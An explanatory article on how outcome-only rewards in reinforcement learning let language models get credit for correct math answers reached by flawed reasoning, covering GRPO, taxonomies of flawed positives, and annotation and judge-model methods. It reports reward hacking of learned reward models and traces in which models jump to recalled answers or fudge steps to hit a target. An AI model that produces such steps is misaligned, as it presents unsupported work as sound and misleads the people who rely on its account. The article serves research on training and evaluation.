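# Correct Answers from Flawed Reasoning under Outcome-Based Rewards

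## Rewarding the answer and not the reasoning

Language models learn to solve mathematics problems partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Most commonly, the score depends only on the final answer. Scoring this way takes little work, but a solution with flawed reasoning gets the same score as a sound one if its final answer is correct.

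When the task is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, one solution divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. Another crosses out the 6 in each number and also gets 1/4. Crossing out digits is not a valid method, and it works on 16/64 only by coincidence. On 36/64 it gives 3/4, when the right value is 9/16. Apart from trivial cases such as 10/20, the only other two-digit fractions below 1 where it works are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A program that compares each final answer with the reference answer, 1/4, gives both solutions a score of 1. If the training set contained only those four fractions, crossing out digits would never be penalised.

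The text between the question and the final answer is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training, including the trace and the answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so both solutions of 16/64 receive the same reward. A process reward depends on the quality of the steps, so it could be lower for the crossing-out even though 1/4 is right. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same distinction between feedback on a final result and feedback on each step.

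When a program can check the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a typical set-up. For mathematics, the model must put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the reference answer. For programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The model also earns a format reward, weighted the same as the reward for a correct answer, for placing its reasoning between two designated tags. The training therefore rewards the presence of a reasoning trace but not its quality.

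### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step. Each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

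$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts for 16/64 end in 1/4, three by division and one by crossing out, and that the other 12 end in something else. The rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The crossed-out solution gets its +1.73 like the other three. (Some implementations score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. The advantages come out the same, because the formula removes both the shift and the scale.)

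The update then raises the probability of tokens (words or word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update treats the line that crosses out the sixes the same as the line that states the answer. If all 16 rollouts are right or all are wrong, their rewards are identical and the group provides no comparison to learn from. For that reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of the algorithm that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout.

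*DeepSeekMath* also defined a process version of GRPO. A second model scores each step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward. A low score for the crossing-out would then lower the advantages of the tokens in that line and any lines before it.

### What counts as a flawed positive

A solution like the crossed-out one is a flawed positive. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, gave a formal definition. Let a* be the reference answer, x₁, …, xₙ the steps of the trace, and â the answer the model gives. The rollout is a flawed positive if

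$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \exists\, t \in \{1, \dots, n\} \text{ such that step } x_t \text{ is logically invalid.}$$

"Logically invalid" needs some care in borderline cases. A trace that asserts 1/4 without justification contains nothing false, but the missing justification should also count as a flaw. Long traces also contain attempts that the model drops or corrects. A mistake that it later retracts does no harm, although the formula, read literally, would count it as a flaw. A sound solution is therefore one in which every step the answer depends on is valid and justified. The flawed-positive share is the number of flawed positives divided by the number of solutions with a correct final answer.

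Flawed positives are easy to confuse with checker errors. If a model answers 1/40 and a sloppy text match accepts it because it begins with "1/4", the checker has made an error that better matching code will fix. In the example with the crossed-out sixes, the checker was right to accept the answer, because the correct answer is 1/4.

A flawed positive also differs from an unfaithful trace. Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects what produced the answer. A model that has memorised 16/64 = 1/4 might write out a division by 16 that played no part in producing the answer. Every line would be valid, so the solution would be sound but the trace unfaithful. Conversely, if the model got 1/4 by crossing out digits and the trace shows this, the trace is a faithful record of a bad method. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) cautioned in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based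 feedback* that written traces need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen inside the network.

### Early evidence, 2022 and 2023

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early form of answer-only training. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They threw away every rationale that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. They note that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

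In using this filter, Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. That seems safe on average, but CommonsenseQA offers five choices per question, so a blind guess passes the filter about one time in five, whatever text precedes it. For questions the model got wrong, they added a procedure called rationalization, which puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, collects a rationale that reaches it, and then deletes the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Part of the training data therefore consists, by design, of arguments produced to fit a known answer. They left the filtering of bad reasoning as an open problem.

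Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much bad reasoning gets past such a filter. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and a base model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the fraction of problems with a wrong answer, separately from trace error, the fraction of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one incorrect step. Trace error is therefore the same measure as the flawed-positive share. For each model assessed this way, human annotators compared its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly with the reference solutions, and marked the first step with a major mistake.

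The most outcome-based model started from five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. The most process-based model learned to imitate the human solutions that come with GSM8K. Each model's answer is the majority vote over 96 samples.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then answer-only training | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
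| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitation, then answer-only training | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |

The first two models perform almost equally on final answers, but their trace error rates differ by a factor of 1.7, which checking only the answers would not reveal. The trace error rates are noisy, however. The low end of each range counts a mistake only if both annotators found it, the high end counts it if either did, and the ranges overlap heavily. The comparison also confounds answer-only training with exposure to human-written solutions, since the imitation model had seen thousands of them and the other model had seen five. The third row comes closer to isolating the effect of answer-only training, and there trace error rose by 0.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The experiment shows that good answers can coexist with many flawed traces,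 but it is much weaker evidence that answer-only training makes traces worse.

What annotators count as a flaw also matters. In one published example, the problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The trace computes 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, which are both correct and relevant, but one sentence has him going out "6 face masks every day". The paper presents this trace as incorrect, though a reader could fairly say that the error is in the wording rather than the mathematics.

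Training a reward model only on whether final answers are right can still help improve reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained such a model, which scores solutions, and its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. Training the few-example model against this reward model, instead of directly against the answer key, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, the reward model also chose among the final samples. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

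*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of reward model on a harder dataset, MATH. To train the process-trained model, OpenAI had human labellers mark about 800,000 individual steps across 75,000 solutions. This model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. The outcome-trained model learned from checks of the final answers. Each model had to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process-trained model's pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

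Those figures still measure how often the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. The solution-writing model was not trained against either reward model, and the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. A smaller experiment removed this mismatch by using the large process-trained model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Labels for whole solutions also worked better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, which an answer check labels as good. They call these solutions "false positives", a term better kept for a judge's mistakes. They add that the MATH dataset arguably exaggerates the problem.

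### Why answer checking became standard anyway

After 2023 the field mostly chose outcome rewards over process rewards. In late 2025, *Escaping the Verifier* described RLVR as the standard way to train reasoning and GRPO as its dominant algorithm. The turning point was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with only rule-based rewards for answers and format.

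Developers reward only the answer partly because answers are easier to supply. An answer key needs a few tokens per question, whereas a worked solution needs hundreds, and step labels need a person who can follow the argument. But *DeepSeek-R1* puts more weight on reward hacking, in which the trained model finds outputs that score well without being good. A learned reward model is a neural network with blind spots, and large-scale training tends to find them. Retraining the reward model to fix them takes more computation and complicates the whole pipeline. DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists two further reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

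The worry about hacking has some concrete support. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when the algorithm added up the rewards of later steps from a process reward model, the trained model produced more and more thinking steps and fewer attempts at a solution. Under a different baseline, it learned to write everything as one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of scoring step by step. Adding a verifiable answer reward helped, though a run with doubled process rewards still collapsed at step 365. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that a process reward model is a learned verifier, so it brings back for steps the weakness that RLVR had removed for answers. Newer process rewards use mixed designs to try to avoid this.

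However, the rule is hard to fool only about what it checks. A rule that compares the final answer with 1/4 will almost always reject a different number, but it will accept 1/4 even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Researchers disagree about the effect over a whole training run. Ding and colleagues hold that it reinforces unreliable reasoning, while *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it encourages correct reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because its researchers suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover for itself.

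## How an invalid solution reaches the right answer

Whether answer-only training reinforces bad reasoning depends partly on how that reasoning reaches right answers. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts these ways into six categories. The researchers used an outcome reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from competitions and benchmarks, and four annotators identified and classified the flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. The table gives the number in each category and a small example, usually from the paper.

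| Category | Count | Example | Why the answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | To find the largest x with x² = 2x, divide by x and get 2 | Dividing by x loses the solution x = 0, which is not the largest |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Get a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the problem asks for numerator plus denominator | Both sums are 29 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Check that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and conclude that it always is | n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is always even |
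| Miracle steps | 21 | Solve a wrong equation, get x = −827, and write x = 73 on the next line | The correct value simply replaces the derived one |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assume that a triangle is equilateral to find its greatest possible area | In that problem the largest triangle is equilateral |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Get x = −5 instead of 5, when the problem asks for the absolute value of x | The absolute value removes the sign |

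Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer by numerical coincidence. A coincidence can also come from the structure of the problem. In one problem, a process P reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. Applying P six times to S₀ gives S₆ = (−7, −1), and the task is to find S₀. Undoing P once takes three operations, but the model counted each operation as a whole application. It therefore undid P twice instead of six times, and still got the correct answer, (−7, −1). P sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so applying it twice returns every point to its starting position, and undoing it any even number of times gives the same result. Nothing in the solution shows that the model noticed this.

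The equation behind the miracle step in the table was a + b + c + d − 437 − 2·234 − 3x = 3600. The model solved it correctly and got −827. Replacing 3600 with 900 gives 73, but the model wrote 73 without making that correction.

The flaw in inductive overgeneralization is easy to miss when the pattern is true. The same method would also lead to the conclusion that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The expression is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

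### One solution with three flaws

A single solution can combine several of these. One problem asks for two functions, f and g, that satisfy a given equation for every positive integer n. The correct answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tries two approaches, and both fail. In step 4, the miracle step, it writes down the correct pair, although nothing before that point leads to it.

The model then substitutes n = 1, finds that the equation holds, and gives the pair as the solution for all n, which is inductive overgeneralization. Even if the pair worked for every n, a proof would still have to rule out other pairs.

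In step 5 the model needs f²(n), which here means applying f twice. Since f(n) = n, the result should be n, but the model writes n², as if the 2 meant squaring. The annotators classify this error as outcome irrelevance because the model has already chosen its answer and does not revisit it. If it had checked the equation with n², the equation would have failed for every n above 1, and the model would have had to reject the correct pair. The mistake makes no difference at n = 1, the only value the model had tested, because 1² = 1.

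With an outcome reward, the model does better by writing this than by admitting after two failed attempts that it has no answer.

### Problems that are easy to answer without solving

The functions f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 are among the simplest, so anyone solving such an equation would try them early. Many problems have answers like this, which are much easier to find than to justify.

An invalid solution can reach the right answer by guessing, and a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. If all 16 rollouts in a group, the size DeepSeek used, were blind guesses, at least one would be right 99% of the time on the multiple-choice question and 1.6% of the time on the AIME problem.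 To reduce guessing, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) kept only questions with an exact answer when they collected physics solutions from three frontier models for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

A problem with endless possible answers may have only a few plausible ones, and models guess among those. One competition problem asks how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude 4 Sonnet found one pair by trial, reported that some others failed, and claimed that there was only one without proving it. The answer is 1, which can be proved from the fact that the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only at a = 1/2 and b = 1.

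Sometimes a model can reach the right answer without valid reasoning because the answer is one of the numbers in the question. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) presents a set of flawed solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. One solution is to a triangle problem that gives lengths of 5, 4 and 3 and has the answer 3. The model arrives at the expression 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is a length greater than 5, and writes that it simplifies to 3. This is false, because the expression equals 3 only when x = 0. Picking one of the three given lengths at random would give the right answer a third of the time.

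When a problem asks for a maximum or minimum, a model can instead guess that the extreme case is symmetric, because it often is. Another of the published problems asks how large the largest root of x⁵ − 10x³ + ax² + bx + c can be if all the roots are real. The model assumes that the other four roots are equal and gets 4, which is correct, but it proves only that the largest root is at most about 4.47. A full proof starts from the coefficients, which show that the five roots add up to 0 and their squares add up to 20. If the largest root is m, the other four add up to −m, so their squares add up to at least m²/4, with equality when all four are the same. Therefore m²/4 ≤ 20 − m², and m cannot exceed 4.

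A model can find the right answer without a valid proof even when the answer is hard to guess. In a problem about an inequality in three variables, a model found the answer (√13 − 3)/2 by testing two special cases. It tried setting all three variables equal, then setting one to zero and the other two equal. The second case gave the correct limit, but the model never proved that the inequality holds everywhere else.

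In other problems, the conditions are so tight that a false start does no damage. One gives f(0) = 1008 and two conditions for every real x:

$$f(x+4) - f(x) \le 2(x+1), \qquad f(x+12) - f(x) \ge 6(x+5)$$

The problem asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumes without justification that f is quadratic and gets 504. Applying the first condition three times gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5), which is the second condition with the inequality reversed. Both must therefore be equalities, which fixes the value of f at 4, 8, 12, ..., 2016. Every function that meets the conditions gives 504, so assuming that f was quadratic could not lead the model to a wrong answer.

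Checking small cases can also produce the right answer, because problem setters usually want the solutions to be findable. Asked for all non-negative integers with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m², a model tried n from 0 to 6 and found only n = 0. It then ruled out a few larger values because the greatest common divisor of the two factors was not a square. That test is invalid because the product of two numbers can be a square even when their greatest common divisor is not. For example, 2 and 8 have greatest common divisor 2, but their product is 16. The model's conclusion that n = 0 is the only solution is still correct.

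In a harder example, the task is to find the last digit of the sum of the 2023rd row of a triangular array of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet found that a key function took the same value at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that it was periodic. The claim was true, because row n adds up to 2ⁿ − n, whose last digit repeats every 20 rows. But a single repeated value is weak evidence of periodicity, and with only ten possible last digits, even a wrong pattern would have had a fair chance of giving the right answer.

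### Answers the model may remember

The answer may also have been in the model's pretraining data, since the 2024 AIME took place more than a year before Qwen3 came out and MATH is older still. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* proposes that miracle steps occur when the model recalls the final answer, fails to construct an argument for it, and jumps to it anyway.

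To test this, the researchers had the model give a final answer with no intermediate steps. They generated 64 candidate answers per problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs as it extends them. The correct answer was among the candidates for 33% to 73% of the samples, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for other flawed positives.

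The result is well above chance on the AIME, even with as many as 64 candidates allowed. Sixty-four different numbers picked at random from 0 to 999 would include the right answer 6.4% of the time, and the lowest of the four benchmark figures is five times that. But if a question asks for a last digit, 64 candidates could cover every possible answer. On an easy problem, the model may also be able to compute the answer internally without writing anything down, which would count as a success on the probe even though the model had not memorized it.

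The 20-point gap between miracle steps and other flaws does not show whether the model remembered the answer, quickly calculated it internally or made a good guess either. Annotators call something a miracle step when the answer appears without a derivation, so miracle steps should be most common on problems where the model can get the answer in one of these ways. All three explanations therefore predict a gap in this direction. The gap is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if it rests on the 21 miracle steps and 110 other flaws in the table.

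Recall does not fit every case either. The correct answer was missing from the top 64 for 17% of the miracle-step problems, and it was present for most of the other flawed positives, where no miracle step occurred. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers claim to have traced miracle steps to recalled answers. In the limitations section, they more carefully call the link correlational and name simple problems, guessable answers and approximation heuristics as other possible causes. The probe results support the more careful version. A sharper test would change the numbers in the problems, or use problems written after the model's training data was collected. Recall would then fail, while guessing or a heuristic would work about as well as before.

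Some solutions are hard to explain unless the model remembered the answer, but a single example picked from many attempts is weaker evidence of this than it seems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a response from Llama-3.1-70B to an AIME problem about pairs of subsets. The response lists seven steps, each describing a calculation the model could do ("derive a formula", "simplify the formula"), carries out none of them, and then gives the correct answer, 245. The problem asks for the last three digits of the sum of a large numerator and denominator, so there is no symmetry to exploit and no natural guess. However, the experiments drew up to 256 samples per problem, and 256 blind guesses at a three-digit answer would include the right one about 23% of the time.

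*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives better evidence that a model will invent a step to reach a fixed answer. Researchers gave a model a student's wrong answer and asked it to write reasoning that led there through a plausible misconception. Often the model instead solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer, a pattern the researchers call "correct-then-fudge". In one case it derived 18 and then altered the computation to produce 36, and in another it found 10 and subtracted something to get 4. The cause is known here because the researchers supplied the answer. A model that remembers a correct answer but cannot derive it would do the reverse, adding an unjustified step to a flawed derivation to reach the right answer.

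In one solution published by Guo and colleagues, the model has to add up the roots of an equation. It states the answer, 12, in its first line before offering a "detailed proof". It then works out contributions of 1, 5 and 9, and adds about 6.19 for the last root. The total is about 21, but the model writes that it is about 12, referring to an "adjustment value". The 12 may have come from memory, but it did not come from the sum.

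### Broken arguments and harmless slips

Guo and colleagues sorted flaws differently, into five types: guessing, circular reasoning, mistakes with inequalities, miscalculation and logical fallacies. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 problems, including 58 that ask for a proof. Logical fallacies account for 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing for 34.1%, which leaves about 6% for the other three types together. These figures cover all solutions with flawed reasoning, including proofs and solutions with wrong answers as well as flawed positives.

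The two lists are hard to match up. "Guessing" covers both small-case patterns and unverified assumptions, which together make up 30% of the flaws in the Qwen model. "Logical fallacies" covers any flawed reasoning that the other types miss, so the largest figure in the dataset is also the least informative. Circular reasoning, in which an argument assumes what it sets out to prove, has no category in the six-part list. Numerical coincidence and outcome irrelevance have none in the five-part list, because they describe why an error did no damage rather than what kind of error it was.

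The inequality errors show how small a fatal flaw can look. In an olympiad problem about functions, the model had established that A + B ≥ C + D and that C ≤ B, and it concluded that A ≥ D. That doesn't follow. If A = 4, B = 10, C = 8 and D = 5, both premises hold but A is less than D. The rest of the solution depended on this step, yet the family of functions it arrived at was correct.

Other flaws do not make a solution invalid. In another of the published problems, a station uses four passwords, A, B, C and D. Each week it picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before, and A is in use in week 1. The task is to find the probability that A is in use in week 7. The model correctly sets each week's probability to one third of the probability that A was not in use the week before, and applies this rule six times to get 61/243. It then checks the result with a general formula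 that contains a sign error, and makes a second sign error that cancels the first. Guo and colleagues count this as a flawed derivation, but by the definition used here the solution is sound, because the answer did not depend on the check and every other step is valid.

For the reflections, a second model, trained with a different reward, worked out that applying P twice changes nothing and correctly concluded that S₀ = S₆. But in a final check, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The paper presents both this solution and the one with the miscounted reversals as flawed, although only the miscount undermines the argument.

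Some errors fall between these extremes, where the answer depends on the faulty step but happens to be right anyway. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the answer, yet they present this one as a flawed positive.

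The 131 flaws in the Qwen model's solutions fall roughly into three groups. Fifteen are cases of outcome irrelevance, which did not affect the answer. Another 34 are missing preconditions, which can often be repaired with one extra line. In the remaining 82 (63% of the total), the written argument gives little or no support for its conclusion.

These proportions depend on what counts as a flaw. In the physics solutions they studied, Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false step, whether or not the answer depended on it, because they thought judgments about a step's effect on the answer would be less reliable. They therefore counted a false claim as an error even if the model later dropped that attempt, but they didn't count a plausible claim that the model had failed to justify. Under that rule, the assumption of four equal roots, offered as a plausible guess, might not have been counted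 as an error.

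## How annotators and judge models find the invalid step

Every count of flawed positives depends on a procedure for deciding what to mark as an error. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such procedure in detail. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, human experts marked the first step that contains an error or recorded that there was none.

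### From a solution to a label

The first task is to split the solution into steps. Models usually separate steps with blank lines, but some leave one after every short remark and others pack several inferences into a long paragraph. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. The model also altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

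An annotator then reads the steps in order and stops at the first error. In one example, the task is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution begins by noting that cosine repeats every 360°, and its second step subtracts 360° to get 208°. Both steps are correct. The third claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and turns 208° into −28°. That is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, so the annotator marks the third step. (The right answer is 152.)

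The fourth step states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true, but the solution should not have reached −28°. Annotators could disagree about whether to call such a step correct, and Zheng and colleagues avoid this by asking only for the first error.

Their guidelines name four kinds of error: mathematical errors such as a wrong calculation, logical errors such as an unwarranted assumption, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. The experts could also use their own judgment. All had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed a qualifying test, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions.

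Three experts first labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never reached three matching labels, about 30% of the total. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Problem set | Solutions labelled sound | Solutions labelled with an error |
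|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the voting rule. Two experts who think a solution is sound agree automatically, but two who think it is flawed must also choose the same step. If all five experts consider a solution flawed, but two mark step 2, two mark step 4 and one marks step 5, no label has three votes and the rule discards the solution. Flawed solutions are therefore probably more common among the discarded solutions than among the retained ones, which would make the benchmark understate how often they occur. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems.

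For MathOlympiadEval, Guo and colleagues used successive reviews instead of votes. The annotators, mathematics graduate students with competition experience, could see the official solution and an automatic check of the final answer. They marked a solution correct only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Each label then went through three rounds of review, each by a different expert. Later reviewers can catch earlier mistakes, but they start from a colleague's label, so their judgments are not independent and are less useful for measuring how much experts disagree.

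Annotators can also decide for themselves what to leave out. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, the four annotators could use a search engine and language models, and they set aside anything they could not judge. They dropped only 5 of the 170 problems, one because it depended on a missing diagram. The problems were generally easier than those in PROCESSBENCH, but PROCESSBENCH's stricter agreement rule probably explains much of why it discarded more.

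### Harmless slips, skipped steps and corrected mistakes

Suppose three attempts to simplify 16/64 all give 1/4 as the final answer. The first divides both numbers by 16 but then wrongly converts 1/4 to the decimal 0.4. The second shows no working. The third crosses out the sixes, marks that step as invalid, and divides both numbers by 16 instead.

Wang and colleagues excuse harmless errors, so the first solution could pass. They count a "jump in reasoning", in which the model leaves out an essential step, as an error, so the second would fail if the problem were hard enough to require showing the steps. For physics, Yeadon and colleagues marked false statements as errors but not plausible unjustified ones, so under their rule the first solution fails and the second passes.

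The definition of a flaw affects some models more than others. For the Qwen model, excusing the harmless errors that the "Miracle Steps" annotators counted would lower the number of flaws by 11%. A model that writes very little is more likely to break a rule against skipped steps. The same annotators noticed that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, often gave truncated reasoning that was hard to assess, and the paper suggests that this may have raised o4-mini's count of flawed solutions. The choice of definition can therefore change how a terse model compares with a wordy one.

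Read literally, Ding and colleagues' definition counts the third solution as a flawed positive. They also prompt their judge model to find the earliest error, with no exception for errors that the solution later corrects. They even suggest that heavy reliance on long self-correction could itself make a solution a flawed positive, since a direct solution is more reliable and more efficient. But length does not make a solution invalid, and the third solution ends up giving a complete argument for 1/4 as well as a warning about crossing out digits.

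By contrast, the judge prompt in the "Miracle Steps" paper instructs the judge to treat self-corrected mistakes, such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2", as part of the search for a solution, not as errors.

Corrected mistakes cause a different problem for automatic step labels. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often have a model continue from a step several times and check the final answers. In one common version, the step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. A continuation that starts after the crossed-out sixes might correct the mistake by dividing by 16 and get 1/4. The crossing-out would then be labeled as a correct step in the training data.

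*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this. A second language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and looks for a later step that explicitly revises or rejects the one being labelled. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure for the labelled step. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote and checked the continuations, the check raised accuracy, measured against human labels, from 61% to 68%. Even the best combination tested, which used a larger checker, reached only 71%.

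This scheme labels the crossing-out as a wrong step, while the "Miracle Steps" prompt would pass the solution that contains it. The two judgments are compatible because one is about a step and the other is about the whole solution. They conflict only if someone fails every solution that contains a wrong step, even a retracted one.

### Checking the whole solution or one step at a time

Expert annotation is slow and expensive (the "Miracle Steps" annotators earned $27.50 an hour), so most large counts of flawed solutions come from a judge model, which is a language model that labels reasoning as valid or invalid. The simplest method is to show it the whole solution and ask for one verdict.

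Guo and colleagues compared this with a step-by-step method, ParaStepVerifier. It splits the solution into steps, merges very short ones with their neighbours, and sends the judge a separate query about each. The query includes the whole solution, but the judge must decide whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone, using the later steps only to see where the argument is heading. The query also lists types of error to look for, such as guessing and circular reasoning. A solution passes only if all its steps pass.

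Guo and colleagues scored the judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of a judge's flags that are right) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that it flags). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a judge needs both to be high to score well. With ParaStepVerifier, the F1 of Gemini-2.0-flash, a small Google model, rose from 75.89% to 83.39%. The researchers also tested the two components separately.

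| Judge | One verdict | Step by step, no error list | One verdict with error list | Step by step with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.91% | 57.56% | 66.67% | 74.29% |
| o1-mini | 60.75% | 68.64% | 65.16% | 71.37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.75% | 71.62% | 77.05% | 82.63% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 75.89% | 73.68% | 82.78% | 83.39% |

For Gemini-2.0-flash, nearly all of the gain came from the list of errors. Adding the list while still asking for a single verdict raised its score to 82.78%, whereas checking step by step without the list made the score worse. The other three judges gained from both the list and step-by-step checking. The full method raised the cost of judging the dataset with Gemini-2.0-flash from $0.37 to $0.97. The much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro, giving one verdict without the list, scored about the same (83.26%) for $9.32.

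These totals favor a judge that flags too many solutions. None of the solutions to the 31 International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a final answer had sound reasoning, so a judge could reject them all without error. The 56 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset, are a better test because the experts found 30 of those solutions sound and 26 flawed. Flagging all 56 would give an F1 of 63.4%. The single verdict from Gemini-2.0-flash scored 62.75%, which corresponds to 25 flags, 16 of them correct. The full method scored 75.86%, which corresponds to 32 flags, 22 of them correct. It caught six more flawed solutions and added only one false alarm, a clearer improvement than the totals show.

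### Combining several verdicts

A judge model may give a different verdict each time it reads the same solution, so researchers often collect several. Zheng and colleagues took the majority verdict from eight readings for the open models they tested. When Ding and colleagues built training data for a judge, they kept a solution only if three readings by Qwen3-32B all put the first error in the same place.

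The rule for combining verdicts matters a great deal. Suppose a judge flags 80% of flawed solutions and passes 80% of sound ones, and errors are independent across three verdicts on the same solution.

| Flag the solution if | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
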